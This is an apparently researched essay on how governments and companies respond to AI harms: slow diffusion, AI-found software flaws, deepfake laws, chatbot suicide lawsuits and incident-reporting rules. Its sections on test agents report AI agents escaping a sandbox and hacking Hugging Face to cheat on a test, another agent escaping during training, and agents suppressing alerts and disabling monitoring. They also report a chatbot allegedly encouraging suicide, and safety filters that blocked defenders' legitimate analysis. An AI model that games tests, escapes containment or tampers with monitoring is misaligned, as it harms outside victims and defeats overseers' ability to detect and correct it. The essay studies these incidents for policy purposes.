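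Electricity is their main historical evidence. According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by just switching to electric power. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

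Diffusion is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because developers could not safely test unreliable software on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

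One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways testers miss. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The example also counts somewhat against the argument, since hospitals were already using the tool when its failure came to light.

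A survey found that by August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is now old, but in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 Persuasion interview, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. This objection matters less for governance, because slow adoption gives regulators time whatever its cause. The critique also argues that AI is more like the smartphone or social media, which took off within years. If so, regulators will have much less time, because any harm that grows in step with AI's use will grow far more before they respond.

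Even slow adoption does not guarantee a good response. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm it causes.

### Who can use AI without waiting?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) notes that American unemployment was still under 5 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he worries more about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and thinks such dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

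Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledged that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A hospital may test a new system for years before using it on patients, but a criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out and may not mind if it fails nine times out of ten.

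Some attacks still take time for other reasons. Making a biological weapon requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. AI may help with the information without removing these obstacles.

Programmers at AI laboratories can use a new model before any hospital or bank has approved it. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI, which suggests that adoption inside a laboratory can be quick.

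In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that faster research matters little by itself because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even self-improving AI would follow the historical pattern. AI Futures Project disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects a self-improvement loop to start within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that estimates based on today's obstacles no longer apply.

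The two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses humans. Both sides agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until it can do virtually everything the best humans can. They also agreed that things would not be normal if someone built and deployed such a system within ten years.

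The two groups disagree about whether a laboratory could build such a capable system that soon. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI does all the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. They admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI does start to improve itself in this way.

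Some recent evidence supports their view. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Kirgis and colleagues published the two case studies behind it in July. AI agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and a laboratory can still gain a lot from agents that do only the engineering.

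Both sides also thought that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. Outsiders cannot respond to a capability that only a company's staff know about.

### Can defenders use the same tools?

For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that AI also helps people defend themselves. Their precedent is automated software for finding security flaws. One kind, called a *fuzzer*, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders could run them too and had better access to their own systems.

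The transition to a more dangerous internet was still painful. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they think government action might have reduced the damage. They expect the transition to AI to be rough too, especially for schools, hospitals and small government agencies.

They prefer this kind of resilience to restricting who can have powerful AI. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep a capability out of reach for longer, a government would have to control who could publish models, and perhaps research too.

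They call some interventions "extraordinary" and judge them by three marks:

- The government restricts an activity because of a predicted harm, without evidence that the harm has occurred.
- The restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- Officials bypass the normal process of government, for example by declaring an emergency.

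Kapoor and Narayanan demand stronger justification for an intervention the more of these marks it has. An emergency order against publishing models, issued because terrorists might one day use them, would have all three. The 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans had only the first, and it turned out well.

Governments have misjudged such restrictions before. The United States once treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. But encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so this history is weaker evidence about restricting a model that is as good at attack as at defence.

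Even a short restriction could help defenders by giving them an *adaptation buffer*, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. How much the buffer helps depends on how fast they work. Suppose AI finds ten serious flaws in a program, and its only maintainer needs two weeks to fix each one. In three months he can fix about six, and an attacker who then gets a similar model can find the other four.

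### How fast do people fix the flaws that AI finds?

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The aim was to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and large companies depend on the code.

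Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported early results on 22 May, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the public counts for the same date in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's dashboard (2026), as updated on 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
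| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

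AI has made detection much faster, but the later steps of the response loop still depend on people. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, though they judged 94 percent of those real. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. A patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not count how many do.

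The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that highly. Anthropic reported many of the flaws without an independent check, so some may not be real, and Anthropic probably misses some patches.

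Many of the reports are also recent. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days while the maintainer works on a patch. Going by Garrity's figures, Anthropic seems to have sent about half of the reports after the end of August, so the 90 days for those reports had not run out by 2 November. But even if all 629 known patches were for the older reports, about three quarters of the older reports would still be open.

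Outsiders have reason to be wary of the exact numbers. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger but 421 on its dashboard. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. It also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, attackers may already have had comparable tools.

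Companies that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these businesses fixing their own software without having to go through volunteers. The comparison is rough, since the flaws they patched may have been less serious. Epoch AI also found a spike in the number of flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft and Google, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it.

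AI-assisted defence seems to work well where somebody has the staff and authority to act on what AI finds. Governments could pay for more of both, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier than building resilience, which requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is not known for being good at this.

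The case for adaptation has a serious problem, because resilience depends on the same institutions whose slowness made people doubt adaptation in the first place. Slow diffusion also delays defences. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for patient care may also take years to adopt it for security.

The software example may not carry over to biology either, because nobody can make people immune to a new virus in the two weeks it can take a programmer to patch a flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps before an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI, but most have to be in place before anyone attempts an attack.

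### Will governments act as the danger becomes visible?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that many stories about AI disasters wrongly assume the public will pay no attention. By then, although AI's economic effects were still tiny, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit and leading scientists had warned of human extinction.

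Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable. He thought its abilities would grow noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate failures and governments time to learn from them. People also listen to experts at least some of the time, and they obviously want to survive.

He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for detecting when the most powerful AI models deceive the people in charge of them. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, for example, or use a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that such methods would catch every case.

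Barnett was more worried about bad rules than about a lack of rules. In 1998 the US Congress passed a copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks, even for people who infringed no copyright. Some critics think the law discouraged research on encryption and left computers less secure.

Attention to AI has continued since 2023, but binding rules have been slower to follow. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the best-known safety bill. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Newsom and several members of Congress objected that the bill addressed future risks nobody had observed. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still found no concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the debate support,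 such as transparency and independent audits.

The California veto complicates Barnett's argument. Politicians were paying close attention, and some of them still concluded that they should wait for evidence of harm. People who see a danger growing can disagree about how much evidence they need before acting.

Barnett's forecast may still come true, since only about a quarter of the period has passed. California has since required large developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, though it does not prescribe the kinds of test he had in mind. But even if the rules he predicted are adopted, they could come too late. In the joint essay, three members of the *AI 2027* group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches the best humans. A rule adopted in 2034 would fit Barnett's forecast but come after two of those dates.

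### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts, and people could agree now on what to look for.

| Question | Adaptation looks more workable if | Adaptation looks less workable if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outside world limit how fast AI can improve itself? | Progress levels off even though AI does most of the research | Progress keeps accelerating, including on work that is hard to check |
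| Is adoption slow where mistakes are costly? | Hospitals and power companies still test AI for years | They soon let it make important decisions with little testing |
| Does AI help defenders more than attackers? | The backlog of flaws shrinks and fewer attacks succeed | Attackers exploit flaws before people install the patches |
| Do governments respond to early signs? | Binding rules follow laboratory tests and small incidents | Binding rules come only after a disaster |

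Some of this work has begun. The joint essay reports work on measures that could distinguish its two futures in advance. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement, the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks between them. The paper still describes resilience as the most neglected defence.

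Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Thompson and Kapoor could agree that a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a government may stop a company from selling it. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom for reasons that others can reasonably reject. Someone who gives more weight to the possible victims may accept weaker evidence as grounds for a restriction.

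The useful observations will also arrive at different times. Anyone can check the patching figures every month, and surveys can track how hospitals use AI. Evidence of self-improvement would appear first inside a few companies. If progress is as fast as *AI 2027* forecasts, a several-month delay in publishing that evidence could use up much of the time available to respond.

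## How has reactive governance of AI performed so far?

Some harms from AI are now old enough to trace from the first victims to the first remedies. Sexual deepfakes have been spreading since 2017, families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Companies usually acted within days or months, while lawmakers, where they acted at all, took one to nine years. There is no good evidence yet that anyone has solved any of these problems.

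### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual *deepfake* is a fake image or video, made with AI, that shows a real person naked or having sex. Deepfakes first spread in late 2017, when an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Journalists noticed within weeks, and Reddit banned the deepfake forum in February 2018. By then other people had the software, and it stayed in circulation after the ban.

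The cause of the harm from deepfakes was clear, but victims who could prove the harm could still have nobody worth suing. The people who posted deepfakes were often anonymous, and American platforms could invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what their users post, as Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains.

In December 2018 a US senator proposed a federal law against malicious deepfakes, but Congress did not pass it. In 2019 Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, and other states followed. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after teenage boys had made fake nude pictures of girls at their schools. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, less than a year after it was introduced but more than six years after the 2018 proposal.

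The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule, which took effect on 19 May 2026. By the next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal rule, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

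The problem had grown much larger in the meantime. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfake videos online, nearly all of them pornographic. According to UNICEF figures cited by Legal 500, people made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 2025. By April 2026 "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude in a few clicks, had been downloaded 483 million times. These figures measure different things, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. But by the time the removal duty began, anyone with a phone could make a fake nude, which had once required some technical skill.

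All these figures predate the removal duty, so they don't measure its effect. Thakker (2026), in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, gives some reasons to doubt that it works. Platforms find copies of a reported image by comparing digital fingerprints, and an altered image has a different fingerprint. Someone with an AI tool can make thousands of variations, and the victim may have to report each one. Some matching systems tolerate small edits, but none can match a newly generated picture to an old one. The victim also has to find the images first, which is often hard.

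The remedy may also cause harm. The Act does not require platforms to verify requests, so a stranger can ask a platform to remove someone's lawful pictures. Thakker, a law student at Berkeley, expects platforms to remove too much in order to protect themselves, as they did after a 2018 law against online sex trafficking. Sex workers who lost their accounts then reported losing income and safer ways to find clients. If this happens again, Congress will have to correct its remedy, which is the last step of the response loop.

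Other governments have targeted the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It is too soon for evidence of the ban's effect. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and in July xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. Mike Masnick, who runs the website Techdirt, condemns the apps but thinks Minnesota's law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. If a court agrees, the state will have to write a new one.

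### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, in the first prominent American case to blame a chatbot for a death. A Belgian newspaper had reported a similar death in 2023, so the problem probably predates the lawsuits.

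Character.AI announced new safety features, including a suicide-prevention message, around the time she sued. A year later it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. The families presumably got compensation sooner than they would have through a trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

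The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. SHOOTonline reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 and that his parents sued in August. They say ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames, among other things, his "misuse" of the product. *From murders to suicides*, a November 2026 Hindustan Times survey of the lawsuits, mentions no verdict.

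OpenAI promised changes on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls about a month later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Bloomberg he was "encouraged" after meeting the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

California's legislature was fairly quick too. The governor signed its companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's similar but narrower law took effect in November 2025. But companies' first annual reports to California on their suicide-prevention work are not due until July 2027, so officials will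 have little information about the law's effects before then.

Customers resisted some changes. GPT-4o, the model in many of the lawsuits, had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, and some of them had grown attached to it. OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 but brought it back for paying customers within days, after they complained. The company removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026.

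Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, reportedly died the day before OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model had given her a schedule for stopping her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that the model was no longer available. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI withdrew the model too late to help her, having first tried to do so six months earlier.

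A later death raises doubts about the parental controls. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, 23 days after he asked ChatGPT directly about suicide. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents say the company never warned them. OpenAI's system can alert only parents who have linked their account to their child's, and it is unclear whether the Habibs had. A safeguard that parents have to switch on will miss many of the children whose parents see no reason for concern.

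Establishing what caused the harm is the slow step here. Investigators can read exactly what a chatbot told someone, which is far better evidence than victims of leaded petrol had, but they can't determine from the transcript what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Statistics may not show whether ChatGPT affects suicide rates either. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so we would expect roughly 27,000 suicides a year in a group that size even if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1 percent rise or fall would be about 270 deaths, which researchers would struggle to detect.

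State governments have gone from sending letters to filing lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust, then letting it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it protects young users better than many competitors do, and that in August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the states are using the approach that won $942 million from Meta.

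The Meta litigation began in 2023 and ended in a settlement in August 2026. On a similar timetable, the suits against OpenAI would end in about 2029. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want the courts to change how ChatGPT treats young users and to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can keep them aligned with human values. A ruling in 2029 could come long after OpenAI has developed the models the states want to prevent.

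### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Hundreds of AI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to help them cheat on the test. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed chronology:

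| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first leave a file in a software store that OpenAI's tests share |
| 26 May | Agents first use the store to reach outside websites |
| 4–5 July | The store fails late on 4 July, and the next day staff notice unusual activity and open a security investigation |
| 6 July | Staff bring a rebuilt store online |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
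| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alarm goes off at OpenAI, and staff begin to stop the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and stops its training |

Hugging Face seems to have noticed the attack on the day it began. It ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Its staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters, which are meant to hinder attackers, blocked some of this work. This slowed the staff down, and they turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

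OpenAI was slower to recognise its part in the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents tampering with OpenAI's systems set off the alarm, and the company found the connection to Hugging Face only while investigating that. OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began. This might have taken longer if the agents had not tampered with OpenAI's systems, though Hugging Face had already found clues that pointed to the company.

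Staff also had an earlier chance to stop it, when they rebuilt the shared store on 6 July. They closed the weakness they had found, but the agents were back on the internet in less than 48 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

An intrusion in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to data connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Hugging Face's security team had spotted its intruders, while Australia apparently depended on OpenAI to discover and report the problem.

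#### The companies' pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. At the end of August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

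California says another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. By the state's account, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. OpenAI apparently had not prepared an automatic halt in the two months since July, whereas the Chicago exchange had one ready before prices fell in 2010.

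Later that month OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. A company can make or reverse such decisions in days because it needs nobody's permission. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself will decide when they are good enough.

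#### Outside investigators

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, only 46 days after the attack began. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in April and May. Some of the agents' activity was also missing from the records, which were still so long that the investigators used AI agents to help read them, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes.

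This is much faster than most accident investigations, and METR and Redwood had no evident reason to flatter OpenAI. But they could look only at what the company agreed to show them, whereas an air crash investigator has the legal power to decide what to look at.

State officials have legal powers, but found them slow to use. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's demands with little more than public material and redacted messages. By then the company had made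 27 such incidents public.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and will keep sharing information with the state (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The figure of 80 may also sound worse than it is, because a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, but outsiders can't tell without details of the incidents.

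The federal response has been lighter. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

The day before, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The six competitors signed within 80 days of the attack, which is fast by the standards of regulation. But the accord is voluntary and, unlike the reporting and audit laws some states have passed, can't be enforced in court.

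### How long did each step take?

The count in the table starts at the first known harm. For the agents, it starts at the beginning of the attack on Hugging Face, because that incident has the best records.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots and suicide | Agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First known harm** | Late 2017 | February 2024 | 11 July 2026 |
| **The public learns of it** | Weeks | 8 months | 5 days |
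| **Someone finds the cause** | At once | Still in dispute | 9 days to identify the agents, 46 to publish an explanation |
| **First remedy by a company** | About 3 months | 8 months | 2 days to end the attack, 12 to 14 to shut down the main model |
| **First state law in force** | About 19 months (Virginia) | 20 months (New York), 22 months (California) | None aimed at it |
| **US federal action** | 7.5 years to the Act, 8.5 to the removal duty | No law aimed at it | Voluntary accord after 80 days |
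| **Evidence that the harm has fallen** | Not yet | Not yet | No, another agent escaped in September |

Nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies works, so all three response lags have not ended. The deepfake lag is already longer than the six or seven years it took to make airbags safer.

Detection was fast when the victim could notice the problem and had a reason to tell people, as Hugging Face did. But a teenager in distress may hide it from everyone, and a girl may not know that a fake picture of her exists. Deciding what to do was the slowest step for deepfakes, although the cause had been obvious from the start. State legislatures did surprisingly well, passing their first laws on both deepfakes and chatbots in under two years. Congress took far longer to act on deepfakes, and state laws do little about websites or app makers based elsewhere.

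Companies made nearly all the early changes, usually after someone embarrassed or sued them. So far, courts have influenced companies more through pressure than through rulings. OpenAI announced its first changes for teenagers on the day the Raines sued, before any judge had considered the case. The threat of liability seems to have worked roughly as it should here, though only after a death. Legislatures did what neither companies nor courts could by imposing a duty that also applies to firms that don't worry about bad publicity, such as most makers of nudify apps.

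### Did the remedies reach the cause?

Laws passed in reaction to AI have mostly dealt with the consequences of its misuse. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images after someone has made them. The EU's ban is meant to stop people from making such images, but they can run image software on their own computers, where no regulator will see it.

The states allege that the underlying fault in chatbots is a design that keeps people talking by agreeing with them. Break reminders and parental alerts do not change that design. If the allegation is right, withdrawing GPT-4o came closer to addressing the cause. But the protests in August 2025 showed that a company that earns money from popular chatbots has some reason not to make them less agreeable. Correction is harder than it was with leaded petrol because the feature that may do the harm is also part of what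 customers like.

The Hugging Face attack has the clearest account of its cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the agents' test had never been solved by any model. These were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Earlier training had also sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two colleagues add that the test gave an agent the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat (Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*).

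Under its plan, OpenAI is limiting the consequences by building stronger barriers around its tests and watching models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It is addressing the cause by changing its training to discourage cheating and reward honesty. The September escape came 25 days after OpenAI published the plan, which is too soon to judge the changes to training, but it shows that the barriers still had gaps.

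Monitoring has weaknesses too. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said in early October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. People investigating boilers and airbags never faced interference from the technology itself. Tampering with monitoring matters more than one further escape, because every later step of the response loop depends on noticing that something is wrong.

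### What three cases cannot show

The three harms are a poor sample because they are all famous. They had identifiable victims, and journalists wanted to write about them. If AI is slowly making students worse at writing, or leading thousands of companies to make the same bad hiring decisions, there may be no identifiable victim or news story, and so no case to include in the table.

The table also leaves out harms that companies corrected so early that few people heard of them. A lawsuit against one chatbot company may have led another to fix its product quietly, and nobody would count that as a success for the courts. The table also cannot show how many people would have died or suffered abuse without the remedies.

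The newest harm got the fastest response, but that doesn't necessarily show progress. At Hugging Face, one technology company was investigating an attack by another, and both had security staff and detailed records. News of the Australian intrusion, which happened the same summer and involved the same company's agents, took 84 days to reach the government concerned.

The damage at Hugging Face was also largely repairable. The company could replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, and it reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. It was therefore acceptable to take nine days to find out whose agents they were. If the agents had shut down a hospital network, patients could have died in that time.

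## What can be prepared without predicting the problem?

Some preparations would have helped whichever company OpenAI's agents attacked, even though nobody could have known it would be Hugging Face. For example, OpenAI could have had an automatic stop for its tests and a legal duty to tell the government quickly. Such preparations need only a rough idea of what might go wrong, and most speed up one step of the response loop.

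### Reporting incidents sooner

A government cannot respond to an accident inside an AI company until somebody reports it. Three American states have passed laws that set a deadline for reporting. California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days after it discovers a "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois set the same limit in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

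The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

| | Usual deadline | If someone is in imminent danger | In force | Outside checks |
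|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 15 days | 24 hours | 1 January 2026 | No audit required |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 | No audit required |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| **EU code of practice** | 2 to 15 days | No separate deadline | Reporting duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Outside testing, with exceptions |

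The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In all three states, an incident generally counts only if it hurts someone, causes a catastrophe (such as more than $1 billion of damage), or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face apparently met none of these conditions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its definition is nearly the same. The EU code does mention cyberattacks, and its five-day rule would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report the attack, assuming the rule covered the models in the test.

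A deadline also doesn't help a company notice an incident. Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare data after 84 days, and a 72-hour rule would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI had found out sooner. A company could even avoid having to report incidents by not looking very hard for them. New York and Illinois limit a related problem by starting the clock when a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by prolonging its investigation.

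Other companies will learn little from these reports. The states keep them confidential and publish only anonymous summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality may make companies more honest, as it does with pilots. But NASA publishes pilots' reports with the names removed, so other pilots can read what went wrong.

The penalties are small. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fines apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

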